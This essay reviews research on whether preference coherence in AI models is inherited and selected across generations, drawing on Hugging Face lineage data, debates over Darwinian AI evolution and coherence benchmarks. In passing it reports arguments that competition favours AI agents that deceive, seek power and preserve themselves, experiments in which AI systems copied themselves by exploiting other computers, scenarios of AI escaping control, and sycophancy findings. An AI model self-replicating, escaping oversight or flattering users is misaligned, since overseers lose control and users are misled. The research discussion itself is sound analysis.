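The best records of descent come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and can list the models they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses data on 1.86 million models to draw family trees. In these trees, a model is a child if someone made it by fine-tuning the parent, compressing it, attaching a small trainable add-on to it or merging it with another model. The tree starting from IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 147 models over five generations. The original had 18 children, and only two of them had children of their own.

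These trees trace descent only through weights, so a model pretrained from scratch starts a new tree even if its developer reused an earlier model's data and code. The trees therefore omit most of the channels above.

Laufer and colleagues measured family resemblance by comparing the descriptions attached to each model, which include its licence, languages and task. They left merges out of this comparison so that every model had one parent. Relatives were more alike than random pairs, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, the reverse of what random copying errors would produce.

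A simple model shows why. Suppose each child equals its parent plus a shift d that all the children share, plus an individual random deviation with variance σ². The average squared distance between parent and child is then

d² + σ²

and between two siblings it is 2σ², because the shared shift cancels. Siblings are closer to each other whenever d² is larger than σ², that is, when fine-tuning pushes all the children the same way by more than it scatters them. In the terms of the Price equation, the shared shift is transmission bias.

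A uniform shift wouldn't reduce heritability, since children would keep all the differences between their parents. But some shifts move children toward the same value, which removes those differences, as happens when successors fall back to a fixed value. For example, fine-tuned models tend to support fewer languages than their parents and to end up supporting English, whatever the parent supported.

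The licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 inheritances, and the task in 23%. If those rates held in every generation and no change ever reversed, 44% of lines would still have their original licence after five generations, and 27% their original task. About 84% of licence changes and 95% of task changes fit a single ordering of types. For licences, that ordering runs from commercial and restrictive types towards permissive and copyleft ones. An unchanged licence is weak evidence of inheritance, because permissive licences make up more than 60% of those reported and many unrelated models share one.

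None of these traits is a behaviour. The person who uploads a model chooses its licence, and software writes some of its documentation. About 30% of the documentation pages of derived models contain phrases such as "automatically generated", so siblings may look alike partly because their makers used the same tools. A fine-tuned model with a new licence may make the same choices as its parent. The trees are good evidence of which models descend from which and how unevenly models reproduce, but they contain no information about whether coherence is inherited.

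### Is it Darwinian evolution?

Hendrycks argued that natural selection applies to AI because AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. He expected AI systems to differ, because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them, and some to spread faster than others. He argued that the third condition is met because any influence of one generation on the next gives "non-zero retention".

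This is correct, but even a very small amount of inheritance passes the test. With a heritability of 0.01, a fixed training method and a selection differential of half a standard deviation, the total gain never exceeds 0.005 standard deviations, however long selection continues. A successor built with the same architecture may also inherit its predecessor's speed but not its coherence.

Hendrycks mostly feared what AI agents would do and want. He expected competition to favour agents that deceive, seek power and preserve themselves. Coherence is a separate trait, because an agent could be erratic in pursuing these ends or perfectly consistent in obeying people. His position implies only that selection can act on coherence if coherence also meets the three conditions.

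Boudry and Friederich answered him by asking how Darwinian the process is. They took this approach from a later book by Godfrey-Smith, which compares evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how faithful copying is, how smoothly small changes affect success, and how far success depends on a member's own features. Typical cases of natural selection score high on all of them. Marginal cases meet Lewontin's conditions but differ in other ways. For example, empires can grow without clearly reproducing, and computer viruses can copy themselves without mutating.

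Their main argument is that people do the selecting. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and AI models meet that test. People decided which systems to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models. Dog breeders have often killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, so dogs are mostly the opposite of selfish. But selection favours whatever the breeders want, and some wanted fighting dogs and got them, so Boudry and Friederich warn that a domesticated system need not be safe.

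Coherence will therefore increase as far as developers and their customers want it and can recognise it. A company that pays for a programming assistant presumably wants one that doesn't undo its own work. But developers who select for agreeableness may also be selecting for preference reversals. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, describes strong pressure from companies, regulators and consumers for systems that are helpful and cooperative, even to the point of being sycophantic. A sycophantic model agrees with whoever is asking, so its preference between A and B will depend on which one the user likes.

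Boudry's later essay *What Does AI Want?* comes closest to the question of coherence. He argues that "goal" means two different things. Evolved creatures have drives that stay the same across contexts and belong to a coherent self that wants to survive, while AI systems have narrow targets that depend on context. He accepts that natural selection in the wild could create unified systems with their own drives, but only after millions of rounds of selection and reproduction.

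Coherent preferences need not include particular goals, such as survival. A chess program ranks positions consistently but has no wish to survive, and decades of selecting for stronger play have not made chess programs harder to control, as Boudry himself observes. Deliberate selection could therefore make AI systems more coherent within their tasks long before it gave them selves, if it ever did. A commenter on the essay expected agents with fairly coherent long-term goals to arrive soon, because agents already pursue goals for about an hour and that span is growing quickly. On this view, the demand for longer tasks produces coherence without a long history of blind selection.

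### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the dispute in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria of fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the environment without such control. One of their ecosystem examples is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Some programs there became parasites on others, though nobody had asked for that.

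HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains why researchers doubt that breeding keeps AI safe. Farmers selected for traits such as coat colour or the taste of milk, which did not affect whether they could control the animal. The researchers expect AI developers to select for cognitive ability, which may weaken the developers' control. They want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under central human control that is "absolute and complete".

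The same reasoning implies, though they do not say so, that developers who choose models by their scores on difficult tasks will raise coherence without measuring it, but only if more capable models are more coherent.

Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control, although anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and many users and competitors then affect which versions spread. Boudry replies that this still isn't blind selection, since thousands of farmers with different tastes bred medieval crops and dogs without a central plan. Boudry adds that varied tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. This is a reasonable answer about which preferences models will have, but a weaker one about whether those preferences will be coherent. Buyers who want different things from a model may all want it to pursue those things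 consistently, much as a farmer who keeps sheep for wool and one who keeps cows for milk both want healthy animals. Some customers are exceptions, such as those who want a model to play any character they ask for.

In July 2026 PNAS published Boudry's letter *Domesticated, not feral* alongside *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even careful breeding can go wrong because evaluation will inevitably be "phenotypic". Developers can examine how a complex system behaves but can't test for every rare and catastrophic failure. Boudry grants the point but responds that dog breeders also worked for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

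Phenotypic evaluation matters for coherence whichever of them is right. A developer can select only for consistency among the choices it tests. A model might rank those outcomes with perfect consistency and still contradict itself on others, so breeding would make models coherent only in some areas. Outside pressure would have the same effect because, as Omohundro notes, it acts only on the weaknesses competitors exploit.

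The case for rising coherence would be much stronger in an ecosystem of self-copying agents. These agents would face rivals looking for weaknesses to exploit, as the replicators in *Agency and Coherence* do, and each copy would inherit its parent's exact weights. The argument from competition needs both competitive pressure and accurate inheritance.

Researchers disagree about how close AI systems are to reproducing on their own. Müller and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability but think it could allow an ecosystem to begin. Boudry considers it plausible that some systems will eventually escape and reproduce, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but he judges current techniques to be far from that point.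 Copying alone would also not let selection make a population more coherent, because exact copies of one model are all equally coherent. Something must first change the weights or the instructions, and the copies must pass that change on.

In another letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to use in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They want risk assessments to examine the whole system around a model as well as the model itself. For coherence, the obvious quantity to measure is the slope from the section on heritability, calculated separately for exact copies, fine-tuned descendants and newly pretrained successors, because a single combined figure would not accurately describe any of them.

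## How coherence is measured and how much models differ in it

Estimating the heritability of coherence requires a score that varies between models and stays about the same on a retest. Several groups have published such scores since 2025, but they disagree about how coherent current models are, largely because some of their tests are much harder to pass than others.

### Forced choices and fitted utilities

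Most of the tests use forced choice, in which a model must pick one of two options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, turned this into a measure of coherence. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The procedure has five steps:

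1. Ask the same question several times, then swap the two options and ask again. Models answer with some randomness, so the result is a probability. If x wins 16 of 20 answers, the model prefers x to y with probability 0.8.
2. Choose more pairs. The 500 descriptions make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so the researchers start with a random selection and then concentrate on pairs that look close and on descriptions that have had few comparisons.
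3. Fit a utility model, which gives every description a number.
4. Use those numbers to predict the model's choices on pairs that played no part in the fit. The share of correct predictions is the held-out accuracy.
5. Draw triples of descriptions and count how often the choices form a cycle. A model that answered at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles.

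The utility model in step 3 allows for inconsistent answers. It treats the utility of each description as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that the probability of preferring x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(v) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below v. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 0.84. The fitting procedure searches for the means and variances that best match all the observed choices at once.

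Held-out accuracy is a better test than the fit, since a statistical model with a thousand adjustable numbers can match some accidental patterns. Held-out accuracy also covers the whole list of outcomes, whereas a cycle involves only three. Neither measure detects reversals under rewording unless the researchers vary the wording. Mazeika and colleagues did this for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, changing the option labels, and rephrasing the question. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all versions.

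### Cycles become rarer in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues compared each model's results with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The more capable models had higher held-out accuracy and fewer cycles, and in the largest models cycles made up less than 1% of triples. In more capable models, the utility that their choices implied for a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, as the expected-utility formula requires. Their preferences were also more similar to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining data.

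These were stated preferences, and the models had nothing to gain or lose by their answers. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead made 20 models from ten providers carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, the model picked one of two questions, most of them from Quora, and then had to answer it. In another, it picked one of two work assignments from GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, and had to start it. The researchers stopped the work after 300 tokens to save money, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

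On the Quora questions, the cycle rate fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. The GDPval tasks showed a similar trend, but it depended on models with a strong position bias, meaning a tendency to pick the first option, or the second, regardless of content. After Wang and colleagues removed those models, the correlation was still −0.60 for Quora, but for GDPval it shrank to −0.25 across 13 models, which is compatible with no relationship.

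Mazeika and colleagues regard position bias as a way of expressing indifference, since a model that has no preference but must answer may say "A" every time. Averaging over both orders of the options turns this into a 50–50 split, and it made the utility models fit much better. Wang and colleagues instead count position bias as incoherence, because the choices contradict one another whatever the cause. Their most extreme case was Llama 3.3 70B, which favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1 on the GDPval tasks.

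A money pump helps to decide between these views. Someone who is truly indifferent between two contracts keeps the one she has if a swap costs $20. A model that always takes the first option pays the $20 whenever the seller lists the swap first. Position bias is therefore harmless if a small fee overrides it and costly if it doesn't, and a test that averages over both orders cannot show which is the case. A bias as strong as Llama's suggests that it would often override differences the model could otherwise recognise. Models that reason before answering had much less of it. On GDPval their average bias was 101 Elo points, against 417 for models that don't reason. (Elo points are the units of chess ratings, and a gap of 400 means odds of 10 to 1.)

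A falling cycle rate also has two possible causes. Suppose a model has a single stable ranking, a over b over c, but follows it in each comparison only with probability p. Its answers form a cycle with probability

p²(1 − p) + (1 − p)²p = p(1 − p)

The cycle rate is 24% for p = 0.6, almost the same as for random answers. It drops to 9% for p = 0.9 and 1% for p = 0.99, although the ranking is identical in all three cases and only the model's decisiveness changes. Both groups found that preferences grew stronger as capability rose, so part of the fall in cycles, and possibly most of it, could come from decisiveness. Decisiveness still matters for competition, because an indecisive agent can go round a cycle by accident. But a low cycle rate is weak evidence that more capable models have better-organised preferences than less capable ones.

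### Graded ladders of outcomes

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a harder test. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote six variations of each, three that weaken what makes the outcome attractive and three that strengthen it. For a coral reef, for instance, the variations might run from slightly slowing its decline to restoring it completely. They then had models compare every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model that prefers the reef's partial recovery to some other outcome should also prefer its full recovery to that outcome.

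Each ladder and comparison outcome together give a series of seven win rates. The series passes if the rate never falls from one rung to the next, and *strict monotonicity* is the share of the 3,000 series that pass. A model that fails has usually contradicted itself, because it prefers the higher rung to the lower one in a direct comparison.

That argument works only if the ladders are in the right order. Ajayi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 146 ladders, revised 35 by hand, and had GPT-5.5 check them all. They kept the 100 for which GPT-5.5 agreed with the intended order in at least 95% of direct comparisons, reconstructed the order exactly from a shuffled list, and raised no strong objection to any step.

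The table gives the percentages for the models that they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Picks the higher rung, reasoning off | Picks the higher rung, reasoning on | Strict monotonicity, reasoning off | Strict monotonicity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 95.8 | 98.5 | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.4 | 99.2 | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 standard | 99.0 | 99.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
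| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 98.6 | 97.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 97.7 | 94.2 | 71.9 | 74.0 |

Nearly every model picks the higher rung when it sees two rungs together. When the rungs were compared with unrelated outcomes instead, no model kept them in order in more than about four-fifths of the series, and the average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. Strict monotonicity produces large differences between models because a series has six steps and a single fall fails it. If the steps were independent, a model that got 96% of them right would pass about 80% of the series, and one that got 80% right would pass about a quarter.

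A statistical test found a significant upward trend in 77% of the series, and a rung's position on its ladder helped predict choices the researchers had held back, so the models were not answering at random. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models respond to how good an outcome is but don't combine these responses into one consistent ranking.

Strict monotonicity is an imperfect measure of vulnerability to money pumps. A fall in the win rate from 0.50 to 0.48 counts as a failure, though a trader could gain little from it. A series also passes if all seven rates are equal, as when a model rejects every rung. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest monotonicity, but its average curve was nearly flat and it had the fewest significant upward trends, at 58%. A flat series can be coherent if the comparison outcome is better or worse than everything on the ladder, but it can also come from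 a model that ignores the rungs. Some of Opus 4.6's lead may therefore come from responding less to differences between rungs. The same caution applies to the GPT-5.4 models, where reasoning raised monotonicity but reduced the number of significant trends.

On this measure, coherence does not rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 mini scored higher than both GPT-5.4 nano and the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Ministral 3B, a very small model, scored 58.2% without reasoning, about the same as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Turning reasoning on helped all three GPT-5.4 models more than moving from nano to the full model did, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score.

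Coherence also varied by subject. With reasoning on, the models averaged 89% on ladders about life and species and 39% on those about personal freedom. GPT-5.4's scores ranged from 90% on life and species to 10% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in the text they learned from, so they are least consistent where people disagree most. This would also explain why reasoning helped least on those subjects. If this is right, a single coherence score misses large differences between subjects, and a successor could inherit consistency on one subject but not on another.

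### Trade-offs and portfolios

Another way to test for stable preferences is to make an option less and less attractive and see when the model stops choosing it. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, had eight models play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. In five scenarios, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as less computing power, more human oversight or deletion, with a severity from 0 to 10. In a sixth scenario, choosing 2 earned the model free time. They collected 50 answers at each level.

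In 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, the level had a statistically significant effect on how often the model took the three points. Chance alone would produce two or three such results at the usual threshold. But Mikaelson and colleagues judged only five combinations meaningfully coherent (the percentage in their introduction corresponds to four), and they detected no trade-off in 26.

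A model can be coherent without making a trade-off, though. The instructions tell the model to maximise its points, and a model that takes three points at every level of severity has a stable ranking in which only points matter. Those 26 combinations reveal more about what the models value than about how consistently they value it. The 46% of combinations that Mikaelson and colleagues classify as having unstable transitions are better evidence of incoherence.

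*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses one of the easier tests. Twelve models, none using step-by-step reasoning, chose between investments, each described by its expected return and its risk (the standard deviation of the return). The paper tested for transitivity, meaning whether a model that preferred a to b and b to c also preferred a to c. Random answers would pass half the time, and the models passed always or almost always.

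The models did much worse when the presentation changed. Moving an investment to another position in the list could change how strongly a model favoured it, as could adding a third, plainly worse investment that should have made no difference. According to Buchanan and Foster, the order of preference stays fairly stable while its strength varies, so these effects change a choice only when two options are close. This gives some support to Mazeika and colleagues' reading of position bias. It also helps explain why these models look so much more coherent than those climbing ladders, because two numbers are enough to rank an investment, whereas comparing religious freedom with a coral reef requires weighing things that have no common scale.

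### The "hot mess" sense of incoherence

Some researchers use "incoherence" for something that forced-choice tests don't measure. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts. Bias is the part that recurs each time, as when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

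incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

They found that errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or acted, and that in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. They concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

This measure can rank people in the opposite order from a money-pump test. The academic with circular preferences accepts the same swaps every time, so her error is all bias and no variance, and she counts as perfectly coherent even though the dean takes her money. Someone with a stable ranking who makes a random mistake in one choice out of ten has errors that are mostly variance, so she counts as highly incoherent.

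Critics also object that the measure is a ratio. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.20, 50% of it variance, and a large one has a total error of 0.04, 75% of it variance. The large model is more incoherent by this definition, although its random error is 0.03 and the small model's is 0.10. A system can reduce both kinds of error and still become more incoherent if its systematic error shrinks proportionally more than its random error.

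A broader complaint is that "coherence" covers several different ideas. Before the study, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had surveyed people about how coherent various entities are, asking both whether an entity seems to pursue one fixed goal and whether it undermines itself. Respondents judged a thermostat more coherent than Google. Critics reply that this mostly shows capable agents have complicated goals. Google has more projects than a thermostat and coordinates them less well, but it can combine far more actions towards a goal. One critic proposed distinguishing *relative coherence*, how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could, from *absolute coherence*, how much it can coordinate at all. An agent's relative coherence could fall while its absolute coherence rises, as when a person learns a new subject superficially.

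Critics add that solving a new problem through a long chain of steps requires consistency from one step to the next, and that AI companies are deliberately training for this. They also argue that a capable system can tolerate some disorder, because the effort of removing it may be more useful elsewhere. This last point weakens the argument from competition as much as it weakens the hot-mess study, because if capability can make up for incoherence, a more capable but less coherent model may still outcompete its rivals.

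The study is still relevant because random errors cause problems whatever their share of the total. But judging how strongly competition selects for coherence requires knowing how much random error a customer encounters, which the ratio doesn't measure.

### How much variation there is to select on

The selection differential S cannot exceed the gap between the average model and the best one. If the leading models form cycles in 1% of triples, even a market that kept only models with no cycles would have an S of one percentage point. The same limit applies to the investment choices, where the models were already close to perfect. On such tests, competition can select only slightly for coherence, so it can't have much effect on a successor's score.

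Selection has much more room to raise scores on ladders. The 15 chat configurations in Ajayi and colleagues' study average 63% strict monotonicity, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Selection of half a standard deviation would give an S of about 7 points. The true spread between models is somewhat uncertain because several configurations are the same model with reasoning switched on or off.

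Which test matters depends on the situations in which incoherence costs something. An agent that only ranks investments by risk and return may already be as coherent as competition could make it. An agent that has to weigh unlike things, such as a customer's privacy against the speed of a repair, is closer to the ladder test. (Whether buyers notice such inconsistencies is a separate matter.)

Selecting models for capability raises coherence only to the extent that the two are correlated. Wang and colleagues' correlation of −0.67 means that differences in capability account for about 45% of the variance in cycle rates on the Quora questions. But their models range from 12 to 57 on the capability index, and customers choosing a frontier model don't consider the weakest of these. Among close competitors, whose capabilities differ less, the same relationship would explain less of the variance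 in cycle rates. In the GPT-5.4 family, the standard model is more capable than mini but has lower monotonicity.

Wang and colleagues checked their results against other measures of progress, including release dates, and nearly all the trends kept their direction. Newer models therefore tend to form fewer cycles on the Quora questions. This trend alone isn't evidence of selection, because transmission bias could also produce it.

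### Why measurement noise lowers heritability

*Test–retest reliability* is the extent to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. For a coherence score, a researcher would test every model twice with independent answers and correlate the two sets of scores. Each observed score is the model's true score Z plus an error e. If the errors are independent of the true scores, reliability is the share of the observed variance that reflects real differences:

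reliability = Var(Z) / (Var(Z) + Var(e))

Independent errors add nothing on average to the covariance in the heritability slope, but they do increase the parents' variance that divides it, so the observed slope is

observed h² = true h² × reliability

If the noise has the same standard deviation as the true differences, reliability is 0.5, and a true heritability of 0.5 appears as 0.25. The estimated cap on the total gain under a fixed training method falls even more, from S to a third of S. Errors in the offspring's scores scatter the points more widely around the line but do not flatten it.

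If a developer picks models by their test scores, the lower heritability figure correctly predicts a weaker response to selection, because the scores partly reflect luck. But if customers choose models by how they behave over thousands of tasks, the lower figure underestimates the response, because errors in a researcher's test don't affect their choices.

Noise can also raise the estimate if parent and offspring make the same errors. For example, a particular wording might cause errors in all of a company's models for reasons unrelated to their preferences. Testing parent and offspring on that wording would then make them look more alike than they are. Using different questions for the two generations would remove this effect.

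Chance especially distorts comparisons on tests that nearly every model passes, because the true differences between models are small. Wang and colleagues' Quora questions give about 2,400 triples per model. A model with a cycle rate of 1% forms 24 cycles, and chance alone would move that number by about five in either direction, or by more because many triples share the same choices. A model with a true rate of 0.8% is therefore hard to distinguish from one with 1.2%.

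The standard error for strict monotonicity would be about one percentage point if the 3,000 series were independent, and about five points if all the series from each of the 100 ladders passed or failed together. The gap between GPT-5.4 mini and standard GPT-5.4 is 13 points without reasoning and 16 with it, so it is probably real, especially since both models answered the same questions. Gaps of two or three points are not reliable evidence that models differ.

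Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows how to measure this noise, although he applies the method to traits such as self-interest and acceptance of human oversight. His *null test* compares two independent samples from the same model, where the difference should be zero, to measure how large a difference chance can produce. Kaplan cites an earlier finding that two unchanged OpenAI models disagreed with their own answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. He also cites an estimate that typical evaluations understate standard errors by 40 to 60%.

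Most of the noise in his tests came from the models' varying answers, not from the AI judge that scored them, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would. The extra questions have to be new, because answers to paraphrases tend to agree. He wrote six paraphrases of each question but counted each group as one independent observation.

Fitted preferences can be highly reliable even when a coherence score isn't. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the randomness setting left the average utilities almost unchanged, with correlations above 0.99. That is good evidence that a model's ranking of outcomes is repeatable. But a coherence score measures the small share of choices that are inconsistent, and that share might not be the same size on a second test.

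Kaplan also found that the reasoning setting can hide a change in a model. He fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice, and with reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, its answers changed steadily as the share of harmful examples grew. The setting alone also changed GPT-5.4 nano's monotonicity, a measure of coherence, by 33 points, more than twice the standard deviation between configurations. Comparing a parent tested with reasoning on to an offspring tested with it off would therefore mostly measure the setting, so researchers need to test both generations in both modes.

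## Resemblance between models retrained from scratch

If reused data, code and training recipes pass coherence on, a newly pretrained model should be closer in coherence to its developer's previous model than to a rival's. Most researchers comparing successive models have measured other traits, such as cooperation, flattery and attitudes to risk. Their results indicate how much of a model's behaviour survives retraining, and one study comes close to measuring coherence.

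### Cooperation

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games from game theory. In the best known, the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets three points if both cooperate and one point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five points and the other gets none. Ten of the games have this kind of conflict between private and joint gain, and a model's cooperation rate is its average share of cooperative choices across those ten.

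The models hardly differed on some traits. Their success at coordinating with a partner ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a standard deviation of only 6% of the mean. A new model that performs about as well as its predecessor here also performs about as well as nearly every other developer's model, so by Godfrey-Smith's standard the similarity is no evidence of inheritance.

Cooperation varied far more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows each line of same-sized models across its releases.

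| Line | Earliest | Next | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, full size | 53.7% (GPT-4.1) | 23.0% (GPT-5.3) | 48.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| OpenAI, mini | 50.3% (GPT-4o) | 38.5% (GPT-4.1) | 6.3% (GPT-5) |
| OpenAI, nano | 15.1% (GPT-4.1) | 1.5% (GPT-5) | |
| Google, Flash | 8.3% (2.0) | 28.5% (2.5) | 56.8% (3) |
| Google, Pro | 56.2% (3) | 35.7% (3.1) | |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | 69.0% (4.5) | 70.9% (4.6) | |
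| Anthropic, Opus | 70.4% (4.5) | 71.5% (4.6) | |

Affonso reports that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's generations and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. The OpenAI comparison starts with a mini model and ends with a nano one, so part of the fall comes from size. Within the GPT-4.1 generation, the nano model cooperated less than half as often as the mini. When models of the same size are compared, cooperation still fell steeply among the small ones, but among the full-size ones it fell by 31 percentage points and then recovered most of that loss. In Google's Pro line, cooperation fell by 20 percentage points in a single minor version update.

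Chance explains little of the changes in the table, since eight of the ten exceed eleven points and the standard error of each rate is at most about five. Comparing the rows is harder because the small models played each other, themselves and programmed opponents, five times per combination, whereas most of the larger ones played only the programmed opponents, once each.

Anthropic's frontier models are the exception, since neither line changed by as much as two points. Both comparisons are between point releases, which may share a pretrained network, and the company's small Haiku models cooperate only about 40% of the time. Affonso also compared the wording of the models' reasoning and found that Anthropic's models formed a tight cluster, while each OpenAI model was closer to another company's models than to other OpenAI models.

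Successive models can have similar averages but behave differently in particular situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated at almost the same overall rate, but in the last of ten rounds, when the opponent could no longer retaliate, the older model cooperated 32% of the time and the newer one 59%. The two Gemini Pro models' overall rates were 20 points apart, but neither model cooperated in the last round. Models could likewise have similar overall coherence scores but differ on particular subjects, because models are much more consistent on some subjects than on others.

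### Flattery and other faults

A developer's models could share a common character even if individual traits vary from model to model. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, tested 18 models from six developers on 18 traits. Each model filled in the blank in short AI-written passages, choosing from five options that ranged from one end of a trait to the other. On 14 of the traits, one end is a clear fault, such as flattering the user, overconfidence, or treating two sides as equal when the evidence favors one.

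For each of the 14 faults, Bosnjakovic ranked the five developers that had complete results, then calculated Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. W was 0.527, far above what chance would produce. Anthropic ranked best or second best on 13 of the 14 faults, and Meta ranked last on ten. On three traits that concern opinions with no right answer, such as optimism about the future of humans and AI, W was 0.289, which is compatible with chance, although three rankings are too few to detect moderate agreement.

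This is weaker evidence of inheritance than it looks. W measures agreement across traits and pools each developer's older and newer models, so it does not directly measure resemblance between generations. The 14 faults also overlap. Five are kinds of flattery or deference, and two are the same trait with the scale reversed. A developer that trained hard against flattery would rank well on all five.

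The variation among each developer's own models is more useful. Depending on the trait, the spread between developers' averages was 0.84 to 2.09 times the typical spread among one developer's models. Each average covers about three models, so chance alone would give a ratio of about 0.58 (one divided by the square root of three). After correcting for this, differences between developers account for roughly a quarter to four-fifths of the variance. That share would be the heritability if any two models from one developer counted as parent and offspring.

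A single model can have a large effect on such figures. Removing an 8-billion-parameter Llama moves Meta from last to third on two of the traits. Anthropic's three models, each from a different generation and of a different size, differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale for false balance. In Affonso's games, Anthropic's small and large models were 30 points apart, so a developer's models can be nearly identical on one trait and far apart on another.

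Bosnjakovic also compared successive generations of models at four companies. The newer model showed less of the fault in 26 of 30 comparisons. Across three steps within a generation, the newer model did so in 12 of 22 comparisons, about what chance would give. Some steps of both kinds also changed the model's size, such as the generational step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Haiku 4.5.

In the Price equation's terms, a fall that all four companies share is probably transmission bias, which is compatible with any degree of inheritance. Bosnjakovic guesses that developers changed how they do post-training, but the study did not test this.

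### Attitudes to risk

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing coherence. The study offered 15 OpenAI models, from five generations and up to three sizes, a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or none. Varying the guaranteed amount from 5 to 15 revealed each model's *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount it values as much as the gamble. The study then varied details that should make no difference, such as the order of the options, the answer format, and whether the model saw the guaranteed amounts together or one at a time. If a model's certainty equivalent changes with these details, the model reverses some of its preferences when the same choice is presented differently, which is a form of incoherence.

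The paper's stability scores are standard deviations and ranges, so a lower score means a more stable model. By this measure, newer generations were more stable than older ones, with a few exceptions among the small models, and larger models were more stable within each generation. Claude Opus 5 was less stable than three other frontier models, although one sentence in the paper calls it substantially more stable. On repeated questions, its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens, while none of the other three exceeded 0.034.

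The models also became more alike in their attitude to risk. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which is exactly risk-neutral. The nano model of the GPT-5.4 generation was still strongly risk-averse, at 7.06, but one generation later all three sizes were within half a token of neutral. The differences between the GPT-5.4 models had almost vanished, so heritability for this step was close to zero.

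Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are stable because they calculate the gamble's expected value, which is the same however the question is worded. Older models came closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the options together or reasoned in writing first, both of which make the calculation easier. But in realistic scenarios, models were stable and risk-averse when a bad result had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing, and unstable when the scenario left open whether caution was called for. Stability may therefore depend on whether a model can find one rule to follow, whatever the rule is.

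Stability on one gamble did not extend to larger stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral towards risk when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but gave up about 8% of the expected value for certainty at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 10% at the smaller stake and 24% at the larger. This need not be incoherent, since a person can reasonably become more cautious as the sums grow, but a successor could match its predecessor on small gambles and differ from it on large ones.

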